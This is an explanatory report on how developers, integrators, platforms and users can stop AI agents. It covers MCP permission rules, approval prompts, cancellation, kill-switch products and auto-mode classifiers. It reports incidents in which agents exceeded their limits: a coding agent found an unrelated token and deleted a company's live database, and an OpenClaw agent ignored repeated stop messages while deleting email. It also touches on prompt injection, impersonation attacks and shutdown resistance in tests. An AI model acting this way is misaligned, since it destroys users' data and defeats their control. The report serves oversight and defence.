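Microsoft rejects a fine-tuning job if the training data contain too much harmful material, and it tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. The test matters more for accidental damage, because every dataset in the study by Cao and colleagues would have been harmless enough to pass the data check. OpenAI also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models, but it is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models.

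### A copy inside the customer's own network

Some customers want to run a model on a network that its developer can't reach. The developer then can't see the traffic or suspend anyone. Anthropic has told a US appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Anthropic could update the model only with government approval.

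This protects the customer from a change in the middle of an operation, but a fix for a serious fault also has to wait until the customer accepts it. The developer at least knows who has the copy and has a contract with them. When it publishes open weights, it may not know how many copies exist or who is running them.

### Why a delisted model keeps running

Open weights are files. Once someone has downloaded them, the model can run without contacting the developer or the download site, so neither can switch it off.

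A licence to use a model's files sometimes has conditions, and the developer may be able to end the licence if a user breaks them. Running the model might then be unlawful, and an established company would probably stop rather than risk a lawsuit. But the model will still run after the licence ends. The developer has to find the user before it can enforce anything, and a fraudster who downloaded the model to write scam emails is unlikely to delete it on request.

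Delisting a model removes its page from a download site such as Hugging Face, but existing copies keep working and other people may have uploaded their own. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such copies for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged versions, many of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The repackaged versions were often under different accounts, and other sites such as Ollama had further copies.

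10a Labs also recorded that an account called Triangle104 disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after the data had been collected. The account had published 936 of the repackaged versions, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them, and it didn't trace the copies people had already downloaded, which a delisting wouldn't have disabled. The removal also didn't affect the 7,228 repackaged versions from other accounts or the original models that Triangle104 had repackaged.

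A developer that discovers a flaw has the same trouble distributing a fix. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) points out that no practical method can guarantee that every public copy receives a safety update or returns to an earlier version. It cites an audit that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety training and tens of millions of downloads.

Delisting can still slow a model's spread. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended these uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, where a programmer can install a model with one command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications tracked how easy models were to install more closely than how many were available. If the most convenient site dropped a model, fewer people would probably build on that model, though its existing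 users might not notice.

Cloud companies can still cut off customers who rent an open model from them. AWS, for example, sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock and can suspend a Qwen customer like any other. However, it may monitor some open models less closely. Its rule for retaining flagged traffic from OpenAI models for up to 30 days doesn't cover the open-weight ones.

### Misuse nobody can stop and users nobody can cut off

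The case against open weights is clearest for deliberate misuse. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. If their makers had used a cloud-hosted model, the developer or host could have suspended their accounts. A person running a local copy has no such account, so anyone trying to stop them has to act through something else they depend on, such as a payment service or a website. The other three quarters are harder to judge because 10a Labs thought their functions could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

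The case for open weights is that suppliers can cut off users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf and its withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 both affected lawful users. A government order forced the withdrawal, and Anthropic objected to it. Perez recounts Anthropic's argument that the safeguard bypass that prompted the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. A business running a downloaded model would have kept working through both episodes.

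Customers can also lose access to hosted models under less obvious contract terms. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock let it end the agreement on 30 days' notice even if the customer hasn't breached it, and suspend service if providing it would become materially more expensive. A customer with its own copy of a model can keep a version that works well for as long as it likes, while everyone who uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard API has to move off it by January.

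Both arguments are sound, but they concern different users. A supplier's veto is most valuable against people who mean harm and most worrying to lawful businesses that depend on the supplier. A developer that publishes weights gives up its veto over both groups and can't later regain it over either. A developer that keeps the model on a server can still choose whom to cut off, but lawful users then have to trust it to use that power well.

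For the refund shop, the answer depends largely on its own staff. If it ran an open model on its own machines, no supplier could shut down the returns desk during the January sales, and its engineer could halt the model without asking anyone. But the shop would also have to notice faults, find and install fixes, and have someone available on a Saturday evening who knew how to stop the model. With a competent engineer on call, the shop might well be safer than it was with a hosted model, since the developer had no way of knowing that the refunds were wrong. Without one, the shop would no longer risk being cut off by a supplier, but nobody on duty could stop the model.

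## What integrators and agent platforms can block

An integrator can block a single action while the rest of the work continues. It can write its own controls or use ones built into an agent platform. The shop's administrator can often configure the built-in controls too.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. The current version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. In MCP, the integrator's program is the "client", and a "server" is a program that offers tools, such as one for submitting refunds.

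### A £900 refund, step by step

Suppose the refund agent's model returns a tool call to refund £900 on an order. On a well-built platform, the call must pass a permission rule, an approval check and a credential lookup before the tool runs, and the program logs what happened.

The *permission rule* starts with an allowlist, a list of the tools the agent may use. The integrator can add conditions such as a maximum amount, and the shop's administrator may tighten them. Here, the £200 limit stops the call. The rule can run in the integrator's program or in a gateway, a separate checkpoint for the agent's traffic. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* describes a gateway that could let an agent read a support ticket but require a person's approval before the agent issues a refund.

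If nobody has written the rule, the £200 limit exists only as an instruction to the model. A customer might then get round it with prompt injection, planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction. MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise*, a post from a Salesforce business that sells such gateways, argues for enforcing the allowlist outside the prompt, which makes an unapproved call fail regardless of what the model has read.

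A badly written rule can fail too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, advises clients to pass a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. That helps when the model has mistyped a date, but if a £900 refund is refused, the model might try five refunds of £180, each within the limit. The rule therefore has to cap the total for each order. It also shouldn't rely on a tool's description of its behaviour unless the integrator trusts the server that supplied the description.

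The *approval check* applies to calls that the rules allow only with a person's consent. If the shop lets supervisors approve refunds above £200, the platform holds the £900 call until a supervisor approves or denies it. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes a commercial gateway that does this.

MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show that person the call's inputs first. But the specification uses "should", which allows exceptions, and it doesn't prescribe any particular form of approval, so an agent that submits every refund without asking can still use MCP.

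An approval setting may also fail without anyone noticing. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (January 2026) announced that human confirmation "now correctly applies" to MCP tools in Agno's software for building agents. The wording implies that some integrators had turned approval on, but their agents' calls had gone through without it. An integrator can check for this by sending a test call that needs approval and seeing whether it waits, though the test won't show whether the supervisor reads requests before approving them.

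At the *credential lookup*, the program fetches the key for the payment service. The shop or the payment company can block the call here by revoking the key. They can also limit the damage in advance with a scoped credential, which works only for certain actions, accounts or periods. For example, a key could allow refunds but not changes to the shop's bank details.

Where the key is stored matters as much as its scope. MuleSoft says its software keeps keys in a vault, fetches them only when a call needs them and doesn't expose them to the agent. If the key is in a file the agent can read, an agent that can run its own commands could contact the payment service directly. This would bypass the permission rule and the approval check, which apply only to calls that go through the program or gateway. Some servers may not require a credential at all. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture*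 (2026) points out that MCP doesn't make authorization mandatory.

Whoever runs the tool server can still refuse the call at execution. MCP requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit how often a client may call a tool, so a payment server could reject the fiftieth refund in an hour. Without that limit, an agent stuck in a loop can repeat a mistaken refund as fast as the payment service will accept it.

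A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent runs and can reach only the files and network addresses that the integrator or deployer has permitted. Sandboxes matter most for agents that write and run commands, because a command can do things that no tool on the allowlist does. The computer or platform has to enforce the boundary. MCP's "roots" feature tells a server which folders are relevant, but according to IntuitionLabs it is only advisory, and MCP's maintainers are phasing it out.

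An agent spends money on computing and on the payments it makes, and a spending limit may cover only one of these. MuleSoft offers budgets that block an agent's requests to its model once the agent has spent its allowance. This caps the cost of running the agent, but not the amount it pays out. If each refund used 2p of computing and averaged £60, a £10 budget would allow 500 refunds, worth £30,000. The shop therefore needs a separate cap on refunds, in the permission rule or at the payment service.

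People need the *log* to know what to stop next, although it doesn't block anything itself. It should show what the model requested, which rule applied, who approved the call and what the payment service replied. The program should write the first entry before it sends the refund. Otherwise, a crash just after the refund is sent can leave the shop with no record of it.

An administrator can also disable the agent, so that the platform refuses to start it. CrowdStrike, a security company, says its software lets administrators choose which agents may run on company computers and blocks the others. Disabling an agent may not halt a run that has already begun. MuleSoft, which has a commercial interest because it sells an alternative, says that on most platforms the only way to stop such a run is to redeploy the whole system, which is too slow in an emergency.

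### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database with one command.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in "staging", a test version of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

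In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas its dashboard would have given the user 48 hours to cancel the deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have restricted the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data, says Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS could have used a token limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make that option obvious. Those limits control where a token works more than what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, even a narrower one might have been able to delete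 the live database.

| Party | What it could have blocked | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's choice to delete, through training, or the command, through a classifier | Crane's account for which model the agent was running |
| Cursor | The command, by requiring approval or by running the agent in a sandbox with no access to the token or to Railway | Crane's account that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands and that it failed |
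| Railway | The deletion, through a narrower token, a confirmation step or a delay | Railway confirms that the token reached the whole account and that the deletion was immediate |
| PocketOS | The agent's access to the token, by keeping it off the machine; the loss of recent data, by keeping its own backups elsewhere | Railway confirms where the agent found the token; Crane's account for the unrelated file, the token's purpose and the three-month-old backup |

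Anthropic was the least able to tell that the deletion was a mistake. The command identified the volume only by a code, and deleting a test volume is ordinary work. Cursor was better placed, since its software ran the command on the user's machine. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to divide the blame between PocketOS and Cursor. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported on the aftermath in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

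Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the rules the agent had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that isn't true. One rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention databases. Even a better-worded rule would have been an instruction that the agent could break.

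Railway had the best chance of preventing the loss, because it could have delayed the deletion whatever the agent intended. Crane says Railway's chief executive heard about the problem within ten minutes, which would have left plenty of time to cancel a deletion delayed by 48 hours. More than 30 hours later, Crane was still waiting to learn whether Railway could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

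Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

### What keeps running after a stop

The PocketOS deletion was a single call, so there was almost no time to interrupt it. The refund agent works through a queue, so someone has a chance to step in partway. Whether that person can stop a refund it has already sent depends on the tool that receives it.

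Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a server stop work on a call when the client cancels it. The server may ignore the message if it arrives after the work has finished or if the action can't be cancelled. Even if the server accepts the message, the tool may keep running. The protocol's documentation for Ruby shows that a long-running tool exits early only if its own code checks for cancellation.

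MCP is even looser about long jobs, which it calls tasks. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work. "Cancelled" on the clerk's screen may mean only that the program has sent the request. This makes Khan's finding that cancelling a run didn't reliably stop actions under way less surprising.

MCP also advises clients to ignore any reply to a call they have cancelled. This prevents an old result from confusing the agent, but the reply might confirm that a refund went through, so the integrator should log it even if the agent never sees it.

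Retries can repeat an action that has already succeeded. If the connection breaks during a call, the July version of MCP requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new number, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). If the payment service had processed the refund just before the connection failed, the customer would receive the money twice unless the service recognised the duplicate.

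A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. It also points out that when a tool pauses partway through a call to ask for approval, the client resumes by sending the call again. The integrator can protect against duplicate refunds by attaching a fixed reference to each one, if the payment service rejects references it has already received.

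Work can also wait in a queue outside the agent. If the agent has handed forty refunds to a background program, halting the agent doesn't remove them from the queue, and the program may have its own retry schedule. The latest version of MCP's task system no longer has a standard request for listing tasks, so the integrator has to keep its own list of task IDs. MCP allows a client to delete its records of a task as soon as it requests cancellation, but an integrator that did so would find it hard to confirm later whether the task had stopped.

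Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a job. A stop command sent to the main agent may not reach them, particularly if they run on other machines with their own copies of the payment key. One remedy is to issue each sub-agent a key that stops working when someone revokes the main agent's key.

Credentials can keep working after an agent is stopped. Closing a program doesn't cancel its keys, and ending a conversation in MCP doesn't withdraw the client's credentials, because the client presents them with each request. A token normally works until it expires or someone revokes it, and a service that checks only the expiry date may keep accepting a revoked one. The token at PocketOS was long-lived and had been created for another purpose. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which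 projects an agent can reach.

### Shutting down the refund agent

A sound shutdown begins with whatever could do the most harm in the next minute. In the Saturday evening case, that is the payment key:

1. Revoke the agent's payment key, but leave staff a separate key so that they can see and cancel pending refunds.
2. Disable the agent on the platform, including its schedules and automatic restarts, so that no new run begins.
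3. Halt the current run and every sub-agent, and keep their logs.
4. Freeze the queue and turn off retries, but don't delete the waiting jobs, because staff will need them to work out what the agent was about to do.
5. Cancel any calls under way and find out how each one ended.
6. Compare the agent's log with the payment company's records, then correct the wrong refunds and contact the customers affected.
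7. Fix the fault before restarting the agent with a new key.

The first step is easy only if the agent has its own key. If the shop's checkout uses the same key, revoking it also stops sales, so the finance manager may well hesitate. Giving each agent a separate key takes little effort and lets the manager stop the agent without stopping sales.

Staff also have to choose whether to let the agent finish its current work or cut it off. Letting it finish makes sense if the only problem is a large computing bill, since an abrupt halt could leave customers without refunds they were promised. Here the refunds themselves are the problem, so the shop should cut the agent off and handle the half-finished cases by hand.

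Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation. Confirming that the shutdown worked shouldn't depend on it either, so the agent's own report that it has stopped isn't enough.

Better evidence comes from the payment company. Its records should show no refunds under the agent's key after revocation, and a test request with that key should fail. If the integrator uses MCP tasks, it should keep checking each one until its status is completed, failed or cancelled. MCP also uses "completed" for tool calls that ended in an error, so staff have to read the result to learn whether the customer received any money.

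They also need to keep watching for longer than the longest retry delay or interval between scheduled runs. If a background job runs every hour, ten minutes without activity is very little evidence that it has been stopped.

### Kill switches for sale

Salesforce and CrowdStrike both sell a "kill switch" for agents. Most of what is known about how well these products work comes from the companies themselves.

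MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, says its Agent Kill Switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything in a customer's account. An operator can let current work finish or cut the agent off immediately, using Slack, Microsoft Teams or MuleSoft's own console. MuleSoft says the switch also revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, so that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". In another announcement, MuleSoft says its central control software enforces the stop rather than relying on the agent to obey it.

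That is a sensible design, but MuleSoft offers no test results to show how reliably it works. MuleSoft also says a "Restore" command can return an agent to its earlier state within seconds, with no manual data repairs. This may be true of the agent's settings and access, but it can't be true of money the agent has already sent to customers, or of a rental firm's deleted bookings.

The switch also depends on what MuleSoft's software can monitor and control. An agent that finds a stray token and contacts a service directly, as happened at PocketOS, might bypass the gateway, and MuleSoft might not be able to revoke a token it didn't know about. MuleSoft sells a system that looks for sudden spending, misuse of credentials, unusual access and runaway loops. That might catch an agent using a token for the wrong job, but it seems less likely to catch a steady series of £60 refunds that are wrong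 only because they break the shop's returns policy.

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. CrowdStrike says a defender can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the corporate network, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the launch version could only block an agent's access to its model, through a gateway connected to the agent. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the user's computer but gave no date. The company's own summary (CrowdStrike, 2026) presents control over model access as the foundation for wider containment.

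Blocking the model, like suspending an account, would leave the integrator's program running with a working payment key. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted by Slashdot, says a kill switch can stop a system but can't undo what it has already done.

CrowdStrike's switch also requires a person to decide to use it (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). If Crane's figure of nine seconds is right, PocketOS's database would probably have been gone before anyone had finished reading the alert.

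## What end users can stop

End users often notice first that an agent is doing the wrong thing, because they know what they asked for. They can deny an action when the agent asks for approval, interrupt the run, withdraw the agent's access to an account, or end the program. Many people first try typing "stop" into the chat, but that may do nothing, because an ordinary message goes to the model, which has to interpret it.

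| What the user does | What carries out the stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Denies an action at an approval prompt | The program, which doesn't run the tool call | The agent, which may try another route to the same result |
| Presses a stop button or sends a recognised stop command | The program, which halts the run | Background jobs, and calls that have already left |
| Types an objection in ordinary words | The model, if it reads the message and complies | Everything, until the model complies |
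| Withdraws access to an account | The company that runs the account | The agent's work elsewhere |
| Ends the program | The computer it runs on | Jobs on other machines |

Denying an action blocks only that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for an alternative path after a denial. A user who refuses one command to delete a folder may soon see a different command with the same effect. Clicking "deny" and telling the agent to keep the folder is safer than clicking "deny" alone.

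### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected it to her email. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses an agent's history because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process.

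Yue's OpenClaw agent started clearing her inbox. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. The agent's notes mention moving mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of it.

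Both of her safeguards were only text, so the software didn't block deletions she hadn't confirmed or recognise her messages as orders to halt. OpenClaw's gateway program does abort a run when a user sends certain phrases. Within days of Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases to include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began to accept trailing exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her commands now appear in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. Because the list existed before the release, a bare "stop" might have worked that evening when her longer messages didn't.

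A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. If a user writes "Stop, you're deleting my email", OpenClaw by default passes the sentence to the model at its next step. Strict matching prevents an instruction like "stop emailing the supplier on Fridays" from aborting the run. But a frightened user is unlikely to remember which phrases count, and a visible stop button would avoid the problem. OpenClaw also has a setting that makes any new message abort the current run, which would suit someone trying the agent on a real inbox for the first time.

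Even a recognised stop command may leave something running. The FAQ tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, so users again depend on the model. All Things How, a help site, warns that the chat stop command ends only the agent's session and that stopping the gateway requires a separate command on the host.

Withdrawing the agent's account access might have been quicker for Yue than running to the Mac. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, so using her phone to remove the agent's permission in her Google account could have blocked further deletions. But a user has to know where that setting is before the emergency. Yue knew what was wrong and had the right to stop it, but she lacked a working control on her phone, and much of the damage could happen before she reached the Mac.

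### How often people approve, and what they miss

The best data on approval and interruption come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

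Anthropic interprets this as people changing their method, from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but most interruptions weren't emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Claude classified the reasons, and the figures cover only one product, used mostly for software, during a few months of rapid growth. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would often find the work finished.

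Claude Code users approved 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve most harmless commands. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

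The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. But low stakes wouldn't explain why people got worse as the prompts accumulated. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found problems with user review, which contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

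In 31 of the reports, the prompt itself was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. At the returns desk, a prompt to refund £60 on a given order doesn't show the clerk whether the purchase is too old. The clerk would have a better chance of spotting an ineligible refund if the prompt showed the purchase date and the policy's cut-off next to the amount.

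One proposed remedy is to let users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

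The rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They tended to say yes when asked, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. At four rules each, 140 rules imply 35 people and 245 overreaching actions, so roughly 60% went through. If every action had required approval, the figure would be about 40%.

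People in Yan's experiment therefore caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants had just practised judging examples, and they saw only 18 actions, described by their everyday consequences. More than a third of those actions were overreaches. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, only one of which was dangerous. Approval seems to work best when prompts are few and readable, and when a fair share of them should be refused.

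### When a classifier answers the prompt

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier decides on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In late October, Anthropic announced that it was extending this default to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version the company introduced in March:

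1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. A fast classifier checks everything else and leans towards blocking.
4. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
5. A block goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way.
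6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. If no user is present, the program ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Error rate |
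|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by its own staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Simulated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers (August version) | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless calls would have about two wrongful blocks, and after each one the agent normally only has to retry. The slower check keeps the rate this low. The fast classifier alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, but it missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases. By adding the slower check, Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions.

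The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes but also the least certain. It represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

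Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a harsher test, with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing servers and software, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of which were file edits that never reached the classifier. A classifier should do worst on ambiguous tasks, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, although users do give ambiguous instructions.

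Among the commands Anthropic showed to testers, auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode is very probably safer for a user who clicks through prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

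Auto mode also changes the user's remaining veto. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users have fewer pointless questions to answer but also fewer chances to notice something going wrong, so the stop button matters more. A classifier built the same way probably wouldn't have caught the Saturday evening refunds, because it would have received the clerk's requests and the agent's submissions but not the purchase dates, which come from a tool.

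### Stop commands from strangers

A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy to abuse. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and took part in group chats on Discord. The case Perez mentions, of an agent that obeyed a stranger with its owner's name, comes from this study.

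The researcher playing the stranger first changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, in a channel where the agent had already refused suspicious requests. The agent compared Discord's permanent user IDs, found that they didn't match and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier attempts, judged identity mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation, and accepted the order to shut down.

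Another researcher got an agent to withdraw without impersonating anyone. The agent had published the names of several researchers, including this one, without permission. The researcher used its apologies to demand more and more, until it agreed to leave the server and refused to answer other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever someone new addressed it. Its real owner reversed the withdrawal with one message.

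These were deliberate attacks on agents with almost no restrictions, so they don't indicate how often false stops happen. They do show why a stop command needs authentication, and why the model shouldn't provide it. A gateway can check the sender's account ID before the message reaches the model, and OpenClaw's gateway can drop commands from anyone not on its allowlist. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but that helps only on Discord. An agent that also reads email needs some other proof of who is writing.

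The strictness of the check should depend on what the stop does. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and Perez notes that pressing it without cause can injure riders. Pausing an agent is usually less dangerous, so the shop could let any signed-in employee pause the refund agent but require a manager to restart it, delete its files or change its permissions. A customer's email that says "stop all refunds" should have no effect, because otherwise one customer could stop refunds for everyone.

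### What an administrator decides for employees

Yue was the owner, deployer and end user of her agent. She could change any setting, but she had nobody to call when it went wrong. A consumer whose agent runs on a company's servers has less control, because they can't physically reach the machine and the vendor decides whether the app has a stop button. They can usually still disconnect an email or bank account and stop using the service.

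An employee may have none of these options. In Claude Code, an administrator can choose the approval mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. An administrator can also list actions that the classifier must always block, even if an employee asks for them, and so can limit what employees approve as well as what they stop.

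Some agent software lets administrators decide who may use which commands. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, describes an optional setting that gives administrators every command and other users only those on a list. Everyone also keeps two commands, which show a help page and the user's own identity. A company that turns on this setting and forgets to list a stop command could leave its non-administrator staff without one.

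Employers have good reasons to limit employees' power to stop the system, since one person's halt can interrupt everyone else's work, and an administrator may know about risks that a clerk doesn't. But the clerk at the returns desk still needs a pause control that works without a manager's permission. The shop also has to make clear that an honest false alarm is acceptable, because an employee who fears a reprimand for stopping the queue may hesitate to use the control.

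### Blame without control

When an agent causes harm after a user has clicked "approve", the company that built it can use that approval to blame the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

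In a 2022 paper, Ben Green found a related problem in government. Green compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how such oversight works. People were mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Green concluded that the policies made flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to frontline staff. The paper proposes requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

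Companies can also shift blame by saying that the algorithm did it. The researcher Kate Crawford calls this "accountability laundering", as *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports. Crawford was discussing the case of Yue, who had blamed herself and called it a "rookie mistake". Yue deserved part of the blame, because she gave the agent access to her real inbox after testing it only on a small one. But she didn't design software that could lose an instruction to wait, or choose which phrases would halt it.

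The evidence on approval supports Elish and Green when prompts are frequent and technical. If people refuse only one in twenty dangerous commands after a long session, their recorded approval is very weak evidence of what they knowingly accepted.

There are still good reasons for users to keep the veto. They know things that nobody else in the chain knows, above all what they meant, and most of auto mode's misses came from misjudging what the user meant. Users also seem to use the veto when the question is worth asking, since they rejected 39% of plans. Without it, Yue would have had to wait for a company to notice that her email was disappearing. The EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them.

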